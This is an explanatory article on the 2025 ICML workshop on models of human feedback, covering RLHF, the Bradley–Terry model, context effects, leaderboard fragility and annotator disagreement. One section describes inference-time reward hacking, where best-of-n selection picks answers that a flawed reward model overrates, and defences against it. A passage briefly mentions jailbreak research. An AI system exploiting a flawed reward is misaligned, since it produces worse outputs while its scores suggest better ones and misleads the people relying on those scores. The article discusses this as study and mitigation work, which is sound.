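# The Second Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA), ICML 2025

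## The 2025 workshop and how it differed from the 2024 one

The Second Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA) was a one-day meeting about how people's judgments are used to train AI systems. It took place on Friday 18 July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in the Vancouver Convention Center. The first workshop took place in Vienna on 26 July 2024.

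Developers train many AI systems, especially chatbots, to produce what people judge to be good. This requires a mathematical model of how a person's judgment relates to what the person actually wants. In the overview on ICML's 2025 workshop site, the organisers wrote that current methods rest on "highly questionable assumptions about the meaning of observed human feedback", and that researchers keep reusing simple models of feedback without asking whether they fit. Their examples were the assumptions that people act rationally, that their feedback is unbiased, and that everyone gives similar feedback and holds similar opinions.

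The overview lists two families of methods. In learning from demonstrations, a system infers what people want by watching what they do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the system learns from people's judgments of its outputs. RLHF dominated the programme, and most of the papers are hard to understand without knowing about it.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. In a video game the reward is easy to write down, since the game already keeps score. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. RLHF gets around this, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, by learning from human feedback in place of a reward function that an engineer wrote. For a language model the usual recipe goes like this:

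1. The developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text. This is the reference policy ("policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, and here the actions are words).
2. The model writes two outputs for the same prompt, and an annotator, the person supplying the judgments, picks the better one. Many rounds of this yield a dataset of preference comparisons.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any output a score that accounts for the annotators' choices.
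4. The developer trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for straying from the reference policy.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of outputs A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 in 100 annotators should pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, so a less probable choice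 changes the scores more.

In step 4 the language model maximises

expected reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy)

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its outputs have moved from their starting values, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of output. Without it, the language model tends to find strange outputs that score well for bad reasons.

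This objective has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each output is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write A or B, and their scores are again 2 and 1. The trained model writes A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, it hardly ever writes B.

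As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the same problem without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express an output's score as β times the logarithm of a ratio, the trained model's probability of writing that output divided by the reference policy's, plus a constant. The constant cancels when two outputs answer the same prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly to predict the annotators' choices.

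DPO is simpler to run, but it does little about the organisers' complaint. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Guo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two approximations behind RLHF. The first is that a score for each output can replace judgments about pairs, and the second is that a reward model will still be accurate on outputs unlike those it was trained on. DPO avoids the second because it has no reward model, but it still assumes that each output has a score.

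### Where the assumptions sit

The three assumptions in the overview are all visible in this machinery.

Rational choice here means the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people make fewer of them as the gap between the two scores grows, and that nothing except those scores affects the choice. It therefore implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what other options are available. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) blamed this assumption for training that can reward responses people do not prefer.

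A developer who treats the fitted score as a measure of quality assumes that the feedback is unbiased, but the score reflects whatever annotators respond to. A 2024 workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, notes the familiar finding that learned rewards often put more weight on an output's length or its agreement with the user than on its factual correctness.

The assumption of a uniform population is easy to miss because the formula gives each output one score and has no symbol for who is judging. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The fitted gap between the scores is about 0.4, the same as if every annotator were mildly unsure. If a model is then trained on that gap with β = 0.1, from a reference policy that writes A and B equally often, it writes A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of annotators prefer B.

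The organisers claimed that the assumptions "remain mostly unchallenged by the community". That was already too strong a claim about the research literature, since the papers by Azar and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues predate the 2025 meeting, and the first edition of the workshop had collected such challenges. The claim is more accurate about practice. *RE-PO* (2026) still describes standard alignment methods as assuming that preference data is clean and that all labels are equally reliable. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (2026) similarly says that DPO and its variants generally assume the dataset is accurate and comprehensive, when real datasets are often sparse and noisy.

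### The event in Vancouver

Six people organised the 2025 edition: Belen Martin Urcelay of Georgia Tech, Micah Carroll of Berkeley, Maria Teresa Parreira of Cornell, Thomas Kleine Buening of the Alan Turing Institute, and the machine-learning researchers Andreas Krause and Anca Dragan. The schedule in ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and included four 35-minute invited talks, seven 15-minute contributed talks, a panel, and two poster sessions, the first combined with lunch.

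Matthew Luebbers of Georgia Tech opened with a talk on explanation and justification in teams of humans and robots. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University followed with lessons for AI from how human societies align their members. Valentina Pyatkin of the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington gave the last talk before lunch, *The Limits of Preferences*, on the tradeoffs between human and AI feedback. Natasha Jaques, also of the University of Washington, spoke right after lunch on fitting language models to people with differing values.

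The panel lasted 55 minutes, and published records differ on who sat on it. ICML's schedule and its 2025 page for the panel both list Stephen Casper, Yilun Zhou, Goran Radanovic and Jaques. The workshop's site lists Hadfield instead of Radanovic. The two ICML pages probably draw on the same database, so their agreement is little extra evidence for Radanovic. A late substitution would explain the difference, and would favour ICML's version if the workshop site was older, but there is no mention of one in either version.

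The 2025 call for papers set rules typical of a workshop. Submissions were four to eight pages, excluding references and appendix. Reviewing was double-blind, and authors could not respond to reviews before the decision. The workshop published no proceedings, so authors remained free to submit the same work to a conference or journal. The organisers asked for unpublished work in progress and for work under review elsewhere.

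They also told reviewers that they were "generally leaning towards acceptance", provided a paper had no glaring technical flaws or ethical concerns. Submissions closed on 25 May, reviews were due on 6 June, and authors received decisions on 9 June. Because reviewers had less than two weeks and the standard for acceptance was low, acceptance is very weak evidence that a paper's results are right. Each paper has to be judged on its methods and on what others found afterwards.

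### What the organisers accepted

ICML's schedule lists 68 papers, 60 as posters and eight as orals, or contributed talks. Seven of the orals have a time slot. The eighth, *CUDA*, a paper on uncertainty and diversity in preference data, appears among the posters with the label "Oral" but no time, so it is unclear whether anyone presented it as a talk.

The table below groups the papers by the main subject of each title, since the schedule does not group them by topic. Some papers could fit in two rows, and another reader would place a few of them differently.

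| Main subject | Orals | Posters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people choose, and learning from noisy or misleading feedback | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Differences between people: personalisation, culture, combining preferences | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Where feedback comes from: users, experts, games, annotation schemes | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Training methods and their theory | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Only loosely on the theme | 0 | 12 | 12 |
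| All papers | 8 | 60 | 68 |

Half of the papers, 34 of 68, are mainly about human feedback in the sense used in the overview. All eight orals are among them.

The largest group of papers takes the feedback more or less as given and covers how best to train on it. Four of its 22 titles mention DPO. Other papers deal with the leash in step 4, including an analysis of RLHF with several reference policies instead of one. Two papers by Adrien Majka, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and, on one of them, Wassim Bouaziz are about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. This is relevant to the workshop's complaint because a wrong model of feedback does limited damage unless people optimise hard for the resulting score, as they do in RLHF.

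Some of the accepted papers are hard to connect with human feedback. One is about rewriting advertisements so that search systems rank them higher, and others cover diagnosing rare diseases and clustering images by artistic style. Three of the twelve loosely related papers share a co-author, Zeming Wei, and are about protecting language models from harmful fine-tuning or from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. These subjects suit an alignment workshop, but not one about models of human feedback. Their acceptance is roughly what one would expect, since reviewers were told to lean towards accepting papers. Reviewers were also told to consider how well each paper fit the theme, so either they read the theme broadly or they gave more weight to the instruction to lean towards acceptance.

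Team sizes varied a lot. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a poster about aligning AI and institutions together, lists 22 presenters, and the oral on the Community Alignment dataset lists 14. A few posters have a single author.

### What changed from 2024

Kleine Buening was the only 2024 organiser who also organised the 2025 workshop. ICML's site for the 2024 workshop lists seven organisers: Kleine Buening, Christos Dimitrakakis, Scott Niekum, Constantin Rothkopf, Aadirupa Saha, Harshit Sikchi and Lirong Xia. Two of the new organisers, Urcelay and Krause, had a paper at the 2024 workshop, written with Giorgia Ramponi.

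The two workshops had no speakers or panellists in common. The 2024 speakers were Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Tracy Liu of Tsinghua University and David Lindner of Google DeepMind. The panellists were Daniele Calandriello of Google DeepMind (one of Azar's co-authors), Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI, Rin Metcalf Susa of Apple, and David Krueger of Cambridge. Two of these eight people were from Google DeepMind, compared with none on either version of the 2025 list.

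The balance of subjects also shifted, at least among the invited speakers. Procaccia works on social choice, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), which Procaccia co-wrote, argues that learning a reward function from many people's comparisons is largely a social choice problem, so the methods can be tested against that field's established axioms. No invited speaker in 2025 took quite that approach. Disagreement between people was still a main subject, but Hadfield approached it through social institutions and Jaques through training methods.

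The two websites carry the same overview, word for word, including the sentence about assumptions going mostly unchallenged, although many contributions to the 2024 workshop had challenged them. The shorter descriptions on the conference's own pages differ. The 2024 description, in ICML's *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, criticises assumptions about rationality and the "homogeneity of the population", and lists computational social choice first among the disciplines the workshop hoped to draw on. The 2025 description has no list of bad assumptions. It calls for more realistic models of feedback, mentions cognitive science instead of social choice, and refers to "human (and AI) feedback mechanisms".

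The main change of scope in the 2025 call for papers was the addition of AI feedback, meaning judgments that an AI model produces in place of human ones or alongside them. The call also dropped "Cooperative AI", the study of how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and narrowed a broad entry on robotics to collaboration between humans and robots, with assistive robotics as the example. The other topics, from behavioural economics to operations research, were nearly identical, and the submission rules did not change.

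The mailing-list invitations show the same shift. Sikchi (2024), in *CfP*, promised discussion of how to keep AI aligned "despite misspecified human models", meaning models whose assumptions about the people giving feedback are false. Kleine Buening (2025), in *ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, wrote "misspecified feedback models" instead and added a question about learning from synthetic feedback. The new wording makes sense, since a model of AI-generated feedback is not a model of a human. Authors were slower to take up the topic, and only three of the 68 titles accepted in 2025 explicitly mention AI feedback or synthetic data.

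The papers themselves are harder to compare because only a handful from 2024 are easy to trace today, and the seven discussed here may not be representative. Two of them are about getting more out of each annotator's time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback*, Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2024) used a language model to turn people's free-text comments into a training signal for a reward model. They report that this recovered the reward function accurately from very few interactions. They tested it on tabular and continuous reinforcement-learning tasks, which are quite different from the open-ended requests people make to chatbots.

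Good annotations are expensive, so Mukherjee et al. (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Feedback*, developed a way to choose which ranked lists to show annotators. They extended optimal design, a branch of statistics about choosing the most informative measurements for a given budget, to ranked lists. Their method covers both absolute feedback (how good is this item?) and relative feedback (which of these is better?). They proved that their estimates of people's preferences improve as data comes in, and tested the method on synthetic and real datasets. They kept the assumption that annotators share one set of preferences.

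Chen et al. (2024), in *Modeling the Plurality of Human Preferences via Ideal Points*, did question it. In an ideal-point model, each person has a location in an abstract space and prefers whatever lies closest to it. Everyone shares the same space, so the method can place a new user after seeing only a few of that user's choices. The resulting reward models matched the best existing accuracy on datasets of text summaries, generated images and personas, and were more efficient. However, the persona data was partly synthetic, and the team called for data that captures more of the variation between people.

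*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but adjusts it for how likely an annotator's choice is to match what that annotator really values. An annotator who cannot tell which of two medical answers is correct will choose close to 50–50, even if one answer is much better, and the unadjusted formula then treats the answers as nearly equal. In a setting where unreliable feedback was likely, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. The adjustment requires an estimate of the annotator's reliability on each question, and a wrong estimate would also make the model misspecified.

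Two more papers in the sample change the training method. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* replaces preference comparisons with examples of good behaviour, because comparisons are noisy, expensive to collect and a risk to privacy. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) looked for better criteria for judging DPO and related methods. The last of the seven papers is the one by Xu and colleagues on irrelevant alternatives. All seven are directly about learning from human feedback, which was not true of every paper in 2025, but the sample is too small to show that the first edition was more focused.

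### No third edition in 2026

*Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) does not list MoFA, although it names only 43 of the 44 workshops it announces. MoFA is also not among the 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) accepted for December. It may have met at a smaller venue, but there is no sign that it did.

The organisers may still have proposed a workshop for 2026, since the list includes only accepted ones. ICML received 247 workshop proposals that year, up from about 150 the year before. Neu and Paquette, who chaired the selection, write that they sometimes had to choose between another installment of an existing workshop and a proposal from a new group on the same topic. Two of the accepted workshops are on related topics. One is about pluralistic alignment, which means aligning AI with people who hold differing values, and the other is called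 *RLxF: RL from World Feedback*.

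## Errors in the standard model of human choice

The Bradley–Terry model covers a choice between two outputs. When annotators choose from a longer list, the usual extension gives each output a share of the choices in proportion to exp(score):

P(choosing i) = exp(r_i) / (the sum of exp(r_j) over every output j on the list)

For a list of two this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The trouble is easiest to see with three.

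### Near-copies and other context effects

Take any two outputs x and y, and any two lists S and T that both contain them. IIA requires that

P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from T) / P(y from T)

The formula above always satisfies this. The sum on the bottom cancels and leaves exp(r_x − r_y), whatever else is on the list.

People's choices often don't fit the standard model. Suppose half the annotators prefer answer A and half prefer answer B, so A and B get equal scores. If we add B′, which is B with a few words changed, it should get the same score as B, so the model predicts that each answer will get a third of the choices. But the annotators who liked A will still choose it, while those who liked B will split between B and B′, so the actual shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The odds of A over B have gone from 1:1 to 2:1, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

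Xu and colleagues argue that preferences about text violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because any message can have near-equivalents, a point they illustrate with the words "dog", "cat" and "feline". In their 2024 workshop paper, they work out what happens when a developer trains on such choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares which answer they get within their preferred kind. Annotators choose among two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The popular answers get 30% of the choices each and the unpopular one gets 40%, so the reward model scores the unpopular answer higher by ln(0.4/0.3), about 0.29. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes both kinds equally often, the trained model would write the kind of answer the minority prefers about 95% of the time.

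They also proved when this happens in a simplified setting with two types of people and one score for each kind of answer. Training favours the less popular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of the answers on offer, counting only lists that contain both kinds. A pair with both kinds is always split evenly, so training favours the majority's choice. With lists of four and a reference policy that produces the popular kind 80% of the time, the average share is about 66%, so a 60% majority is not enough. Oddly, the error gets worse when the reference policy already leans towards what people like.

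Their test on a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, used a single prompt about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and chose its own fuller answers over shorter ones from GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases when trained on pairs, but did worse than guessing when trained on lists with three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. With one prompt and simulated annotators, the test shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

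Developers mostly collect pairs, and Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is "not pronounced" with pairs. In their setting, ordinary reward-model training and DPO both worked on such data. They also suggest that a developer with longer lists could break each choice into several pairs, but they did not test this.

Pairs don't solve the problem for every method, however. Inclusive learning trains a language model so that its output probabilities reflect how many people prefer each output. In one example, there are ten possible messages of the popular kind and m of the other, and the trained model writes the popular kind with probability 15/(15 + m). That is the correct 60% when m is 10, but 13% when m is 100. The researchers expect such methods to favour long answers, because long messages have more possible wordings than short ones.

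Voting theory has a related property with the same name: a group's choice between two options should not change when a third becomes available. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF chose the majority's favourite of two options, but gave almost all its probability to the other when a third was added. However, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) proves that RLHF agrees with pairwise majorities under fairly mild assumptions about people's preferences.

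Psychologists and marketing researchers have documented other ways, besides near-copies, in which a list affects a choice. In the decoy effect, a clearly worse option makes the option that beats it more attractive. In the compromise effect, extreme options push people towards the middle one. Shuhan Zhang, Zhi Wang, Rui Gao and Shuang Li presented a model of such effects at the 2025 workshop, in a talk listed on ICML's schedule as *Deep Context-Dependent Choice Model*. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the later version.

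They start by letting an option's score depend on the other options on the list. Each option has a base score, plus an adjustment for each other option, each pair of other options, and so on. In the example above, all three base scores are 0, and B and B′ each lower the other's score by ln 2, or about 0.69. The exponentials of the scores are then 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives exactly the shares 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Removing B′ returns B's score to 0.

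The number of possible adjustments grows exponentially with the length of the list, so Zhang and colleagues use a neural network to learn them from the options' features. The network turns each option into a vector, averages information from all the vectors into a summary of the list, and uses the summary to adjust each vector. One round captures the effect of single rivals, and each further round adds one order of interaction. Researchers can therefore limit the order of interaction and see which orders affect the predictions, which is difficult with earlier networks that mix all the orders together. Zhang and colleagues report that the model predicted choices at least as well as the best existing methods on synthetic and real datasets.

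The best argument for the simple formula is how little data it needs. According to *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019), the smallest model in its family that allows for context effects has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters for n options, compared with n − 1 for the simple model. For 100 options, that is 9,899 against 99. A network that works from features avoids learning each pair of options separately, but it still has more to learn to allow for these effects. Pairs also contain little evidence about them, because a pair has no third answer to act as a decoy or a copy. The simple formula therefore looks like a reasonable choice for a developer who collects only pairs, but a worse one for, say, a customer-service tool that learns from which of several suggested replies an employee sends.

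### How few votes decide a ranking

Even when the data are pairwise comparisons, the fitted scores can depend on very few of them. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two language models, also use the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into a ranking. At the 2025 workshop, Huang, Shen and colleagues gave a talk on an early version of *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), which examines how many votes one would have to remove to change which model ranks first.

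Nobody can try every possible subset of 57,000 votes, so they use a first-order approximation. It estimates how changing each vote's weight from 1 to 0, which removes the vote, would affect the gap between two models' scores. They then drop the most influential votes and refit the scores from scratch to see whether the order has changed. The search starts with the models whose scores are closest and takes under three minutes on an ordinary computer for about 50,000 votes. The refit confirms that every flip they report is real, but the search can miss flips, so a ranking that passes might still be fragile.

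These are the removals that changed first place, with two sports datasets for comparison:

| Dataset | Judge | Removed | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
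| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena swaps the models in first and second place. In both votes, one of the top two models lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th.

This is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model itself. Basketball games have objective winners, yet the NBA ranking is more fragile than every AI leaderboard in the table except the human-judged Chatbot Arena. Fragility mostly means that the top two are nearly tied and the data are noisy. The removal is also a worst case, since losing two votes at random would almost never matter. A narrow lead on such a leaderboard therefore means very little. Error bars don't fully solve this, because Huang and colleagues also found cases where dropping a few votes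 erased a lead that was clear even after allowing for uncertainty.

They attribute MT-bench's robustness to its expert annotators and its 80 carefully designed questions. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and they found that sensitivity depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more fragile than those based on AI votes. They did not test whether a few comparisons could similarly change a chatbot trained with RLHF.

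### Protection against a wrong model

If the model of choice might be wrong, one option is to correct its predictions with the choices people actually made. The poster *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), by Xu, Ye and colleagues (a different Xu), applied an established statistical method for doing this. Xu, Ye and colleagues aim to find the policy whose outputs people would most often prefer to the reference policy's, so they need to estimate a new policy's win rate from existing comparisons.

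Developers can get the estimate in two simple ways. They can use a preference model to predict how often the new policy's outputs would win, which works if the preference model is right. Or they can reweight the real choices, so that an output counts double if the new policy is twice as likely to produce it as the reference policy is. This works if the reference policy's probabilities are right, but developers may not know them when other models wrote the outputs in the dataset.

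The doubly robust estimator combines the two. For each comparison between outputs 1 and 2, it computes

(predicted win rate) + ½ × (w₁ − w₂) × (z − g)

and then averages over the dataset. The predicted win rate is the preference model's prediction for the new policy's outputs against outputs 1 and 2. The weights w₁ and w₂ say how much more often the new policy writes each output than the reference policy does. The value z is 1 if the annotator chose output 1 and 0 otherwise, and g is the predicted chance of that choice.

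Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the new policy always writes A, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The new policy's true win rate against the reference policy is 65%, because half of the comparisons are between A and B, where A wins 80% of the time, and half are between A and A, where the win rate is 50%. A preference model that always predicts 50% would put the win rate at 50%. In the half of the data that compares A with B, the weights are 2 for A and 0 for B, and people choose A 30 percentage points more often than the model predicts. The correction averages 30 points on that half, or 15 points overall, and brings the estimate back to 65%.

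"Doubly robust" means that the estimate converges on the truth as the data grow if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is much smaller than either. If both are badly wrong, the estimate may be too. In the example, a developer who also believed that the reference policy writes A 80% of the time would get 59%.

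The proof also assumes that the new policy never produces any text vastly more often than the reference policy did. That assumption is harder to satisfy for long texts, and the training method caps extreme weights, which removes some of the correction. The target is what people would choose, including their mistakes, so the method doesn't address whether annotators choose what is good for them.

In a test with film reviews, where the true win rate was known to be 68.1%, the estimate with both parts wrong had a much larger error than the others and hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons. The error fell sharply when either part was right. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4o preferred summaries from models trained with the new method to those of seven DPO variants in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. The 98.5% was against the method proposed by Azar and colleagues, which has the same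 objective. The margin is so large that this baseline may have been poorly tuned.

The gains on dialogue were smaller. With a Bradley–Terry preference model, the method beat PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, 57% of the time and performed about as well as DPO. A version with a more flexible preference model did best on prompts like those in training. On a broader set of prompts, the method roughly matched DPO variants designed for noisy labels. GPT models judged all of these comparisons, so we don't know how people would judge them. Still, the simpler methods did fairly well on dialogue, even though Xu, Ye and colleagues chose that dataset because the Bradley–Terry model probably fits it badly.

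### Optimising an imperfect score

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as a system optimises a flawed score harder. It uses best-of-n, a method that needs no further training of the language model. The model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, is prone to the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, and the highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model has overrated. Suppose the scores are right except in the top 5%, where a higher score means a worse answer. The chance that at least one answer falls in that range is 5% with one answer, 40% with 10, and 92% with 50. Best-of-n picks such an answer whenever there is one. As n increases,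 true quality therefore rises at first and later falls, while the score keeps rising.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. They call reward hacking inevitable. That is a bit strong, because the theorem also allows quality to keep rising, to fall from the start, or to fall and then recover. The problem is manageable because there is at most one peak to look for.

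The proposed hedge is to optimise the score less. In soft best-of-n, the system picks among the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 it ignores the scores, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which a higher score no longer goes with higher quality among the answers the system would pick. It can also choose n for ordinary best-of-n, or tune a new variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of answers at random. Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the exact solution of the RLHF objective, so a developer can use it to imitate different values of β without retraining the model.

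An artificial test used 60,000 answers to one prompt, with the scores made wrong only in the top 5%. When n was about 50 or more, the tuned hedge gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. A more realistic test used reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Hedging kept performance at its peak in the cases where hacking occurred. If a reward model was always at odds with true quality, the best setting was to ignore it.

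However, HedgeTune needs some true-quality scores for calibration. In the realistic test, these scores came from another reward model, which has flaws of its own. The paper suggests using a stronger but more expensive judge or, where only preference data are available, an ordinary search over settings. True quality rises before it falls, which is also a good defence of simple reward models. A score that is wrong in places can still improve the output, provided the developer stops optimizing in time.

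### Whether annotators have preferences to report

All of these methods assume that an annotator's choice reflects some preference. Survey researchers have doubted this kind of assumption since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this doubt to RLHF in their position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. ICML 2026 gave the paper a spotlight, a distinction for a minority of accepted papers.

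One paper distinguishes real preferences from answers with no opinion behind them, opinions that people make up on the spot, and errors such as misreading the task. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases where someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, the paper attributes 57% to having no opinion and 32% to opinions made up on the spot. Those shares describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that most annotations lack a real preference.

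In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's judgment of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. More consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, so averaging the ratings does not remove the effect of inconsistency.

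There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Annotators are called "inconsistent" when their ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, vary a lot compared with their ratings in general, not when they give different answers to the same question. Someone who distinguishes sharply between mild and serious prompts about self-harm could therefore count as inconsistent. The filter also drops everyone above the median, which is half the annotators. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

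The majorities come from samples of five annotators, so a prompt near the cut-off of 50 can flip easily. The appendix reports 17 flips when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half votes, but it is unclear how the 18.6% follows from those counts.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people's choices between texts were secretly swapped. Participants didn't notice 91% of the swaps. This fits the idea that many choices have little basis, though a person can also have a real but mild preference and forget which text they preferred.

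The standard model can account for some of this. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, one can call that a weak preference, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many opinions that people form on the spot, and they think clear differences in quality probably do produce stable judgments. In their data, most annotators' ratings also vary less within a theme than random grouping would predict. But they object that the formula cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to the wording. They say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

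They estimate that checking for the problem by showing annotators 5% of the items twice would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. This would expose people who answer at random, but not someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

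## Disagreement between people, and whose preferences count

People who choose consistently can still want different things. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users like short answers, 40% like long ones, and each user picks the kind they like 90% of the time. The short answer wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that into a score gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, in favour of short answers. The true gap is +2.2 for users who like short answers and −2.2 for users who like long ones, so the fitted gap is wrong for every user.

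A system that maximises this score gives everyone the short answer. Users overall would pick that answer 58% of the time, but those who like long answers would pick it only 10% of the time. A system with access to each user's group would match the user's choice 90% of the time in both groups. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 58% more precise.

If the groups were the same size, the fitted gap would be zero, as if nobody cared about length. The trained model would then write short and long answers in the same proportion as the reference policy, and every user would sometimes get the kind they didn't want. So averaging can serve all users badly, not just a minority, as Jaques warned the workshop in *Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning*.

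### Why annotators disagree

In the first half of the workshop talk on the limits of preferences, Pyatkin argued that dissenting annotators often just see things differently. Averaging would be reasonable if they were simply making mistakes. As evidence, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, which Pyatkin co-wrote, examined the individual labels in two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had published only the combined verdicts. They counted a pair of answers as divided if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

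The researchers then sorted samples of the divided pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset came from vague requests, where the two answers were based on different interpretations. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, perhaps because some annotators missed them or minded them less than others did.

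The researchers inferred these causes from reading the pairs, and they agreed with one another only moderately. With one label per annotator, it is also impossible to tell whether that person would choose the same way tomorrow, a problem discussed in the previous section. Still, it is hard to call a preference for a shorter answer a mistake.

Standard reward models score two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagree about which is better as when they agree. One model, trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5, put the answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they were strongly split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead predict a bell curve of scores for each answer, with a wider curve for answers that divide people. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair from MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model's score gaps identified the divided pair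 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The bell-curve model identified it 62% of the time, and predicted which answer an annotator would choose as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model did.

A developer could use this to set aside pairs that people are divided on, or to have the chatbot ask what the user wants. But the width of a curve only shows that people disagree about an answer, not which user wants what.

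### What annotators get to choose from

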